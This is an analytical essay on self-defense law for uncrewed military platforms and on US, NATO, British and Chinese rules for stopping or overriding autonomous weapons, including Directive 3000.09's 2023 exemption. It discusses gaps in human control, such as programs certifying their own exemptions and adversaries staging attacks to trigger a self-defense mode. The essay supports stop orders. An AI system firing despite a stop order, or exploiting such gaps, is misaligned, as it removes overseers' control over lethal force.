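# Self-Defense Rules for Uncrewed Military Platforms and What They Imply for AI Systems That Must Accept Shutdown

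## Deciding whose self-defense it is when no one is aboard

Armed forces distinguish three levels of self-defense. Individual self-defense is a person's right to protect their own life and the lives of others. Unit self-defense is a commander's authority to use force to protect the unit, which may be a platoon, a ship or a task force, from an actual or imminent attack. National self-defense is the state's right to defend itself, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves where "an armed attack occurs". Governments usually decide on it at the highest level and must report what they do to the UN Security Council.

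Lawyers and soldiers worked out all three with people in mind. An uncrewed platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle with no one aboard, whether remotely operated or autonomous. It has no life of its own to protect, and it may not count as a unit. Whoever writes its rules has to decide whose self-defense it would be if the platform fired on an attacker.

### What triggers unit self-defense and what limits it

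Unit self-defense matters most here because it lets a commander act within seconds, without asking the government. *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* (2012), by Charles Trumbull, gives the fullest legal account of it. Trumbull, a US State Department lawyer writing in a private capacity, draws mainly on the US Standing Rules of Engagement and the Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement, a 2009 model text by officers from the US, Canadian, Australian and British militaries. Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders on when, where and against what a military may use force.

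A hostile act or a show of hostile intent triggers the right of self-defense. A hostile act is generally an attack. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which an opponent shows by making immediate preparations for it. The Royal Australian Navy's manual of international law gives examples of these preparations, which Captain Stu Waters of that navy repeats in an essay on Australian policy. They include an aircraft maneuvering into a launch profile, a fire-control radar locking on, bomb-bay doors opening, and sonar picking up the sound of torpedo-tube doors. Waters warns that the other side may well be looking for the same signs.

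When the right of self-defense applies, force must still be necessary to meet the threat and proportionate to it, meaning that its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what the threat requires. Many national ROE allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or are not reasonably available, and commanders should give a warning if there is time. The authority to use force ends when the hostile act or hostile intent ends. US forces may pursue an attacker only while the attack or the threat of one continues.

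The strict view of imminence goes back to 1837, when British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*, which Canadian rebels had been using. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In one of Trumbull's hypothetical cases, Spartan troops stationed in a friendly country learn that the men who attacked their patrols are meeting in a warehouse. The troops could destroy it, but nothing suggests another attack is imminent, so unit self-defense probably does not cover the strike.

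These tests matter most in peacetime. In an armed conflict, combatants may attack enemy forces without waiting for a threat, so a commander relies on self-defense mainly against attackers who are not lawful targets on other grounds.

### How far an order can restrict it

American commanders have the strongest version of the right. Under the 2005 Standing Rules, they "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense" against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A US handbook for military lawyers adds that rules of engagement may never limit this right, and that international agreements, such as those on the stationing of troops, may never be interpreted as limiting it.

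Australian policy is narrower. According to Waters, Australian joint doctrine treats self-defense as an inherent right of individuals and nations but not of units. A unit has the right unless ROE or a superior commander modifies it, and a ship may defend units from outside the Australian forces only if its ROE specifically authorize that. Waters compares two hypothetical Australians. A corporal in Afghanistan has already been fired on once from a truck and sees it turn back toward him. A frigate captain off Yemen sees a jet turn back for a second run after its first missile missed. The corporal may shoot regardless of his ROE, but the captain must first know whether the ship's ROE have limited the right to self-defense.

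Waters openly argues for a change of policy. His evidence about behavior comes from his own experience, but it is telling. When he taught warfare officers, he found it hard to invent a situation so threatening that a student would fire in self-defense. Students usually chose to take the first hit and ask for wider ROE. Australian texts also disagree with one another. The navy's law manual calls unit self-defense non-derogable, meaning no one may suspend it, and Trumbull cites an older Australian defense publication to the same effect. The Sanremo Handbook records the international split without resolving it. Some nations treat unit self-defense as a right and an obligation, others treat it only as a right, and some let higher authority limit it.

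Air-defense units work under a further layer of control. In US and NATO practice a commander sets one of three weapons control statuses:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets that they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

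Even the most restrictive status, weapons hold, therefore allows self-defense. A missile battery under weapons hold may still shoot at an aircraft that is attacking it. This makes sense for a crewed unit, since the order limits what the crew may do for the mission and does not require them to die rather than shoot. Weapons hold differs from a stop order, which is any authorized command to cease an action, disengage or shut down. Air defenders have a separate emergency command, "hold fire", which tells crews to stop shooting and, where the equipment allows, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching their targets.

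If an engineer copies the self-defense exception to weapons hold into an uncrewed platform, the platform is permitted to fire even when ordered not to. Whether that permission is justified depends on where the exception comes from.

### Where unit self-defense comes from

No treaty codifies unit self-defense. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein regards it as national self-defense on a small scale. In his view, the state itself is responding when a soldier fires back, and one unit's response is no different in kind from a response by the whole armed forces. Hans Boddens Hosang, a Dutch specialist in military law, similarly holds that a unit represents the sovereign state and exercises self-defense at the tactical level as the government does at the strategic level.

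Trumbull finds this unsustainable, for reasons that bear on uncrewed platforms. A government may decline to use force in national self-defense, as South Korea did after the 2010 torpedo attack that killed 46 of its sailors. American commanders, however, are obliged to defend their units, and it would be odd if every soldier had a duty to use a right that belongs to the sovereign. UN peacekeepers also have a right of self-defense, although the United Nations is not a state. Finally, a state can delay its response in national self-defense, as the United States did from September 11 to October 7, 2001, whereas a unit must act while the threat is present and against its source.

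Trumbull argues instead that unit self-defense is a separate right in customary international law, which forms when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe they must. His evidence includes ROE, treaties and UN resolutions. A 2001 agreement between the United States and Nicaragua on drug smuggling preserves the "inherent right of self defense" of each side's officials, not of the two countries. In 1996 the Security Council "recognized" the right of the stabilization force in Bosnia to defend itself, when it could have authorized the force to do so instead. Trumbull concedes that the record has gaps, because many governments keep their ROE secret. The available evidence comes largely from the United States.

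Trumbull leaves open whether unit self-defense is merely a "logical extension" of each soldier's right to defend themselves and their comrades, or whether it attaches to the unit as an organic whole, as the Australian military lawyer Dale Stephens describes it. Self-defense for an uncrewed platform depends on which view is right.

Dinstein's and Trumbull's accounts can be applied to drones, though neither was writing about them. If Dinstein is right, the source of the right is the same with or without a crew, since a drone belongs to the state as much as a frigate does. But the right then belongs to the government, which may decline to use it. If unit self-defense extends the rights of soldiers, no order can take it away from them, but it covers a machine only where force used to protect the machine also protects a person. Stephens's version is the most favorable to the platform. The traditional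 US definition covers the defense of a "force element, including individual personnel thereof", so an element seems to be more than the people in it, and an uncrewed ship could be one. Even so, the commander holds the right and the obligation.

### What there is to defend

The easiest case is when people are nearby. US unit self-defense extends to other US forces in the vicinity. If an uncrewed escort shoots down a missile heading for a crewed destroyer, protecting the destroyer's sailors is the whole justification, so it hardly matters that the escort has no crew.

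With no one nearby, the platform's legal status becomes important, and the authorities disagree about it. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, found no settled answer even on whether such a craft is a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", but it requires a flag state to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master, officers and crew, which suggests that the drafters imagined people on board. Treaties on marine pollution define the word much more broadly. Schmitt and Goddard were firmer about warships, which the Convention describes as under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". They concluded that, on a plain reading, an uncrewed vessel could not qualify under the law at the time, though practice might change that.

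Five years later the US position was the opposite. According to the U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), a state may command, crew and operate a warship remotely, without the commanding officer or crew on board. The Navy may designate an uncrewed vessel a United States Ship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it "by remote or other means". This is one government's reading of the same definition that Schmitt and Goddard interpreted, and a handbook by itself does not bind other states.

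The two sources differ less on immunity. Warships and other state vessels on non-commercial government service have sovereign immunity, so foreign authorities may not arrest, search or seize them. The U.S. Navy holds that all its uncrewed systems are sovereign property and immune from foreign jurisdiction, whatever the status of the ship that launched them. Schmitt and Goddard consider this claim sound even for craft that are not ships, because immunity protects state property in general. They cite a more cautious German naval manual, under which an uncrewed craft has immunity to the extent that a ship with immunity controls it.

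Immunity makes it wrongful to seize the craft, but it does not follow that anyone may shoot to prevent the seizure. Schmitt and Goddard do not discuss force in defense of the craft itself. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, argues in the Naval Law Review (2021) that the destruction of an uncrewed system can, in some circumstances, entitle a country to use force in national self-defense. She assigns this right to the state, not to the platform. Military ships and aircraft abroad are what lawyers call "external manifestations" of the state, and immunity gives them a protection similar to that of territory. Stamper reasons that this holds whether or not anyone is on board.

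Past practice supports Stamper's argument less than the analogy does. States that have invoked Article 51 have often complained of property damage. But Stamper examined a Harvard compilation of their letters to the Security Council from 1945 to 2018 and found that a breach of territory, a possible loss of life, or both accompanied every such complaint.

A platform can also be worth more than its price because of the secrets it holds or the mission it serves. Stamper notes that seizure may hurt a state more than destruction, because the captor can study sensitive equipment. A drone that watches for submarines ahead of a crewed fleet protects that fleet, and its loss exposes people who may be many miles away. UN peacekeeping offers a precedent for extending self-defense to protect a mission. The rules for the 1964 force in Cyprus covered UN posts, premises and vehicles under armed attack, and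 in later missions the UN extended self-defense to armed resistance against the force's mandate. Trumbull treats it as an open question whether national forces may go as far.

### Who holds the right

Schmitt and Goddard offer one answer in which the platform needs no rights. When a warship sends a drone to inspect a vessel it is entitled to visit, the ship exercises the right and the drone is equipment, like the inflatable boat that carries a boarding party. A warship passing through an international strait may launch helicopters to guard itself, and by the same logic it may launch uncrewed craft. This holds only if the ship actually controls the craft closely enough for the act to remain the ship's. That condition would be hard to meet for a vessel that crosses an ocean alone for months.

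In the U.S. Navy model, an uncrewed vessel can be a warship in its own right, so it needs no mother ship. In war, states may use warships with or without a crew to exercise belligerent rights, such as capture and blockade, but military commanders and personnel must conduct "the direction and execution" of those rights from any platform. This condition concerns belligerent rights, not peacetime self-defense, but it would be strange to require human direction for a blockade and not for a decision to return fire. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers how much of that decision a commander may hand over to software in advance.

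Under one of the two models, the captain of a nearby ship holds the right of self-defense. Under the other, it belongs to an officer who may be ashore. A captain on the scene usually has their own people at risk and can claim unit self-defense in its ordinary form. An officer on another continent whose only vessel in the area is empty still holds the title of commander, but has no people there to protect.

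### Whether force that endangers people may protect a machine

Much of the difficulty disappears if the platform fires only at equipment, or materiel targets, such as incoming missiles and explosive drone boats. In open water, the risk to bystanders may also be small. The decision is harder when the attacker has a crew.

Under the UN's basic principles for law enforcement, which Trumbull cites, officers may fire at people only in self-defense or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. International criminal law leaves more room for defending property. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described self-defense as covering a person's property as well as their body. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court excuses reasonable and proportionate defense of property, but only for war crimes and only if the property is essential for survival or "for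 accomplishing a military mission". That clause protects individuals from punishment but does not authorize armed forces to adopt such a practice.

US rules for guarding military property show how an exception can work. Guards may use deadly force where it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft or sabotage of assets "vital to national security". The proper authority must have designated the asset as vital, and should do so only if its loss would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission. Guards may therefore kill to protect an object, but only if a named official has decided beforehand that what the object does for the country justifies it. These rules cover guard duty, not encounters between warships, so they are only an analogy.

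American conduct supports the same conclusion. By Stamper's reading, US guidance on collateral damage gives expected property damage less weight than expected civilian deaths and injuries. In a war game she describes, US military teams responded to the loss of an aircraft. Every team approved strikes on the attacking state when a pilot died, but none did when only a drone was lost. The game tested retaliation rather than immediate return fire, but it shows that officers treated the two losses very differently when everything else was similar.

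### Three incidents

On December 15, 2016, Chinese forces seized an underwater drone that belonged to the USNS *Bowditch*, a US survey ship, about 50 nautical miles from the Philippine coast. China said it acted to keep the device from endangering navigation. The United States called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back, and China returned it within about five days. Under all the legal positions, the United States had a legitimate complaint, and the disagreement over whether the drone was a ship did not affect the outcome. A claim of unit self-defense is much harder to support, because no one had fired or threatened to fire, and any resistance would have endangered the sailors picking the drone up.

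Iran's attack on a US Global Hawk was far more serious. On June 20, 2019, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed the large surveillance drone, worth some $176 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in Iranian airspace, and the United States said it was in international airspace. If the US account is right, firing the missile was a hostile act. If the drone had carried a system that could destroy the missile in flight, using it would have endangered almost no one. Once the missile hit, that threat was over, so strikes on Iran would have had to be justified as national self-defense rather than defense of the drone.

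President Trump approved such strikes and then called them off. He wrote at the time that a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States reportedly carried out cyber operations against Iranian missile systems instead. It made a stronger legal claim only later. In August 2019 it described the loss to the Security Council as part of a series of "hostile acts". In January 2020, after killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, it called the loss an "armed attack", but still listed it with other incidents.

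That last claim depends on how grave a use of force must be to count as an armed attack, which is disputed. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defense. Stamper reports that the critics mostly applied the Court's test. Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson, two American legal scholars, thought most observers would allow only responses short of military force, partly because the attack could not have killed anyone. A UN special rapporteur called the label of armed attack "questionable". US allies did not take a position on the law. Stamper's best counterargument comes from cyber operations. Experts agreed in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* that significant property damage can meet the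 Court's test even without casualties.

Iran's seizures in 2022 were closer to the *Bowditch* case. On the night of August 29, a ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard began towing a Saildrone Explorer, a small, unarmed sailing drone that carried sensors, in the Persian Gulf. A US patrol ship and a helicopter closed in, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. On September 1, an Iranian navy frigate seized two more in the Red Sea. Two American destroyers responded, and the frigate released the drones the next day. Iran, like China before it, cited a hazard to shipping. The US Navy called the first drone US government property and said it held no sensitive or classified information, so secrecy was not a reason to fight for it.

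In 2022 crewed ships protected the drones by arriving on the scene, and no one fired. The ordinary rules then applied. If the Iranians had threatened the patrol ship, its captain could have defended it, and the drone would have been incidental. But none of the platforms in these incidents could shoot, so the incidents show what a government will do for a lost or captured machine, not how other states would judge a machine that killed someone to avoid capture.

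### A borrowed claim

None of these authorities gives the platform its own right of self-defense. Trumbull assigns the right to soldiers and their commanders, Schmitt and Goddard to the parent ship, and Stamper to the state. The U.S. Navy goes furthest in treating an empty vessel as a full warship, by giving it a remote commander and crew. The platform's claim to protection therefore rests on the rights of others, and it is strong when people are nearby or depend on the mission but weak when only the machine would be lost.

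It is unsettled whether an officer ashore who commands a single uncrewed ship has the same right and obligation to defend it as the captain of a crewed one. Read literally, the US Standing Rules might oblige that officer to fight for the ship. US restraint in 2016, 2019 and 2022 suggests that the government does not read the rules that way, although governments hold back for many reasons and rarely state their legal reasons.

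A less familiar part of the Standing Rules fits an uncrewed platform better. When service members act as part of a unit, the 2005 edition treats their individual self-defense as a subset of the unit's, and the unit commander may limit it. An American commander may therefore order a sailor under threat to hold fire. If that order is lawful when a person's life is at risk, it is hard to see why a machine in the same unit would be entitled to ignore it.

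## Deciding what the platform may engage without an order

A missile can reach an uncrewed boat before the officer responsible for the boat finishes reading the alert. If an uncrewed platform is to defend itself, someone must therefore decide in advance what it may shoot at without a further order. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. The current public edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons into classes and requires some of them to go to senior officials for approval, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

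### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that an operator can intervene and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system may track targets, rank them and time its shots, but it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group".

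Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as much as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognize and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack. That would make the Altius semi-autonomous, although it could plausibly run as an autonomous weapon.

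The distinction is even less clear for groups of targets. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. A gun on an uncrewed boat would raise the same problem if an operator selected a group of attack craft that then split up.

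Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. The reviewers verify, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
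- the weapon completes engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks for more input;
- its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and things that are not targets;
- a legal review has taken place.

### What the 2023 edition added

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted some defensive weapons from senior review. Navies and armies had for decades used point-defense weapons, which destroy incoming missiles, shells or drones at short range, just before they hit. The exemption covered supervised weapons that protected crewed platforms and staffed installations from "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to handle each one. If an uncrewed platform's weapon chose its own targets, even to save the platform, it still had to go to senior review.

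The 2023 edition changed this in paragraph 1.2.d.(3), which exempts operator-supervised weapons "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of crewed platforms | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt if on board or networked |
| Defense of staffed installations | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is elsewhere |
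| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt |
| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for crewed platforms and installations; no condition for uncrewed ones |
| Permitted targets | Anything but humans | Materiel |
| Who may request a waiver | The three reviewing officials | Any one of four officials |

The new paragraph keeps the limit to materiel targets but drops the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks, along with the words "local defense" and "intercept." As written, the exemption could cover a gun that shoots down a surveillance drone that has followed the boat for an hour. An operator would have had ample time to make that decision, and lack of time was the main reason for exempting such weapons.

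The directive exempts a weapon that protects sailors from senior review only if it is meant for attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It drops that condition for a weapon that protects an empty hull, even though the legal claim to use force is stronger when sailors are at risk. The directive gives no reason for the difference. The drafters may have reasoned that a faulty gun on an empty boat has no crew of its own to hit, but it could still hit a fishing boat nearby.

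### A gun on an uncrewed boat

Take a remotely piloted patrol boat with a rapid-fire gun. In its automatic mode the gun picks out and shoots incoming missiles and explosive drone boats. An operator ashore watches through the boat's cameras and can stop it. The directive's flow chart puts four questions to whoever proposes such a weapon:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or is its only intended use semi-autonomous?
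2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon against materiel that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations from time-critical or saturation attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon against materiel that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise it goes to senior review, and the department may not develop or field it if the reviewers refuse.

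The patrol boat's gun doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, even if operators plan to select targets by hand on most days. That exemption covers only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, and this gun has one. (To be exempt under the 2012 edition, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms also had to select no new targets if communications failed.) But the gun does qualify for the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels, so it needs no senior review, though it would have needed one under the 2012 edition.

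Small changes to the example change the answer. If the boat's task is to screen a crewed destroyer, the gun defends a platform with people on board, and the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks applies again. If the gun may fire at swimmers or a boarding party, no exemption applies, because its targets are people. Nor does one apply to a boat that searches for enemy vessels to sink, because it is no longer defending anything. Just Security mentions a reported American project of roughly this kind, Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

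A crewed attacker is the hardest case. Suppose a speedboat with four people aboard races toward the patrol boat. A gun that tracks the speedboat's hull is aiming at equipment, but its shells will kill the crew. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the definition of materiel, and its own text does not settle whether a vehicle with people inside counts. The 2012 wording, which excluded "selecting humans as targets", did not settle this either. A rule-writer who wants the machine to fire on its own only at missiles and uncrewed craft should therefore write that limit into the weapon's own rules.

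The rules of engagement still govern when a weapon exempt from senior review may fire, so firing in peacetime requires a hostile act or hostile intent. The weapon must also allow appropriate human judgment, meet the directive's testing requirements and undergo a legal review. Commanders in the field may not use or modify it for purposes outside the exemption without approval. A task force captain who wanted to use the patrol boat's gun to clear a harbor of hostile craft, for example, would need approval from the senior reviewers.

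The exemption removes the second review by officials outside the program. The directive calls for a written record that a weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding. A working group can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a military department or agency requests it. A program office with a strong interest in a quick answer may therefore be the first to decide whether "defending" describes its weapon.

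### The waiver for urgent need

If the boat's gun falls outside the exemptions, perhaps because it must also be used to seek out targets, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 edition, the officials who conducted the review could request a waiver, but it could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 edition lets any one of four officials request the waiver, and its waiver clause no longer includes the exception for the legal review.

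This loosens the rules less than it appears to, because the 2023 edition separately requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver clause does not cover that requirement. A waiver would remove the senior officials' checks, including their duty to verify that the legal review had taken place.

A provision of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. The rule also applies to any later version of the directive, but it does not cover exemptions. A gun that qualifies as defense of an uncrewed vessel needs no waiver, so the secretary does not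 have to report it under this provision.

### Objections and replies

Critics have argued that the 2023 exemption makes it easier to field armed ground robots. It covers "vehicles" as well as vessels, so an army could put an automatic gun on an uncrewed vehicle, describe it as protection for the vehicle, and avoid senior review. The nearest bystander may be miles away at sea, but a ground robot may operate in a town, where a car approaching quickly could be carrying attackers or civilians.

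The exemption's limit to materiel targets answers part of this objection. Soldiers on foot are a common threat to a ground robot, and the exemption does not cover a weapon that selects them as targets. But it could cover a gun that fires at drones and vehicles. Once that gun is in service, allowing it to fire at people may require little more than new software. The directive requires a senior review for such a change, but compliance would depend on officials recognizing that the change needs one.

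The revision was a substantial change for uncrewed platforms, because a class of weapons no longer needed the approval of three senior officials. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported in January 2023. He said the aim was to make the language clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon, and that the directive only set requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon. He was describing the revision as a whole, and his description is fair because the revision kept the definitions and the two-stage review.

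Human Rights Watch objects to the directive's approach more than to any one paragraph. It campaigns for a treaty against weapons that work without meaningful human control, and it has argued since the 2012 edition that an internal policy cannot replace a treaty. The department can waive or rewrite its own policy, and the policy binds no other country. Horowitz's description of the directive supports both of these points. Whether they are faults depends on whether one thinks these weapons should be banned or only carefully supervised.

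There is little public evidence on how well the supervision works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review had existed for more than six years by then. Perhaps no one had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps developers had kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid it. The department has not said enough to tell which. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

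### What "governable" requires

The 2023 edition also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI capabilities with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and "the ability to disengage or deactivate ...". The principle applies to AI in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a gun exempt from senior review must still meet it.

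This principle is the closest US policy comes to requiring that a weapon accept a stop order, but it applies only to systems that behave in unintended ways. A commander may also need to stop a gun that is working as intended, because a ceasefire has begun or because the incoming aircraft turns out to be friendly. Other parts of the directive cover that case. Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions, and an operator-supervised weapon must let them end an engagement.

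The directive leaves open several matters that an engineer would need to settle. The principle sets no time limit for deactivation. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets a loose one, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but does not specify which levels are unacceptable. The directive also does not specify who may give a stop order or which order prevails if two officers disagree.

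The directive's provisions on deactivation also contain no exception for self-defense. An air-defense crew under weapons hold may shoot back when attacked, but nothing in these provisions lets a weapon keep firing because it is under attack. A designer who added such an exception would make the weapon harder to reconcile with the definition of operator supervision on which its exemption depends.

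Practice may fall short of the written policy. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The auditors surveyed projects that included weapons that recognize targets. Their finding concerns the guidelines in general and does not show that any weapon lacked an off switch, but it is a reason to check that a weapon has one rather than assume so from the policy.

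### The update that the White House ordered

The 2023 edition was due for replacement within months of the summer of 2026. On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the secretary of war to issue an update to the directive within 90 days, which meant by September 3, and to review it every year. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.) 

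The memorandum requires AI systems in general to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", though it does not mention self-defense, by people or by machines. It also requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". Switching the system off would count as corrective action, but so would patching its software a week later. For a gun that fires many rounds a second, the older language about disengaging and deactivating is the more useful standard. The memorandum also bars vendors from disabling military AI without the government's approval, which concerns who may issue a stop order more than whether the machine obeys it.

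The deadline passed without a public text. Relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had not published a new version by late September. None appears to have been published by early December either, so it is not known whether the department has finished the update or whether the new edition will keep the exemption for uncrewed platforms. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 edition is the best available guide.

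The hurry has worried some in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent the Pentagon a list of questions about the update, beginning with how it would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, in the hope that a country hosting US forces would then restrict their access to its bases or airspace. A self-defense mode is an obvious target for such a trick, because an adversary who knows what the boat treats as an attack can stage one when a neutral ship is in the line of fire.

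Outside analysts want the update to settle different questions. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon explain how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group, and where AI agents that plan operations and propose actions fit among its classes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a single weapon system. That change would matter for the patrol boat if a drone overhead found the target, software ashore selected it, and the boat only fired. The current directive already exempts some networked defenses but does not make clear which part of such a network must carry the override.

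CSIS also notes that the directive is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, although the department did have to reissue the 2012 edition, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. The much faster annual review could let the department correct a bad exemption quickly, but it also means that a boat designed under one edition may enter service under another.

### The Senate's override clauses

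Congress may write some of these requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, with a section on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include methods for intervention or termination;
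- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy, although the administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

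The clauses on termination and manual control would be firmer than the present policy. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons without an operator override, which are allowed if senior officials approve them. The Senate draft would require supervision and a means of termination for the systems it covers. A statute would also stay in force if the Pentagon changed its policy. But "manual control" is an awkward term for a boat with no sailor aboard to take over a gun by hand. The nearest equivalent is remote control, which depends on the radio link that may have failed.

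Along with its safeguards, the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Most of the language on safeguards came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, which *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes as an effort to keep authority over lethal force in human hands.

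The override clauses are best read as a committee's proposal unless the enacted text contains them, since committee approval did not make the Senate framework law. The Arms Control Association judged that summer that the framework faced an uncertain path to final passage. The House Armed Services Committee had already approved its own version of the defense bill on June 5. That version was less detailed, but it would also tell the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive.

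### Other governments and the United Nations

NATO's position is close to the American one. Its 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "governability", under which AI applications must allow people to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behavior. Like the Pentagon's principle, it is limited mainly because it addresses unintended behavior and not an order to stop.

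Britain puts more weight on human involvement and less on the ability to switch a weapon off. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. A boat that defends itself inside a fixed zone against a fixed list of targets might meet the British standard even if no one were watching it.

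China gives termination the most prominent place. In a working paper for the UN expert talks in 2022, it separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- no one can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it can evolve by learning, in ways that exceed human expectations.

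Acceptable weapons, by contrast, remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

How strictly this requires a stop order depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable or only one. If it must have all five, almost no weapon would qualify, and a manufacturer could escape the ban by adding a working off switch, however indiscriminate the weapon was. If one is enough, every weapon that no one could recall after launch would be unacceptable, including many ordinary missiles. The first reading fits the text better. China's position therefore supports the principle that people must be able to stop a weapon, but its proposed ban would restrict very few weapons that anyone is likely to build.

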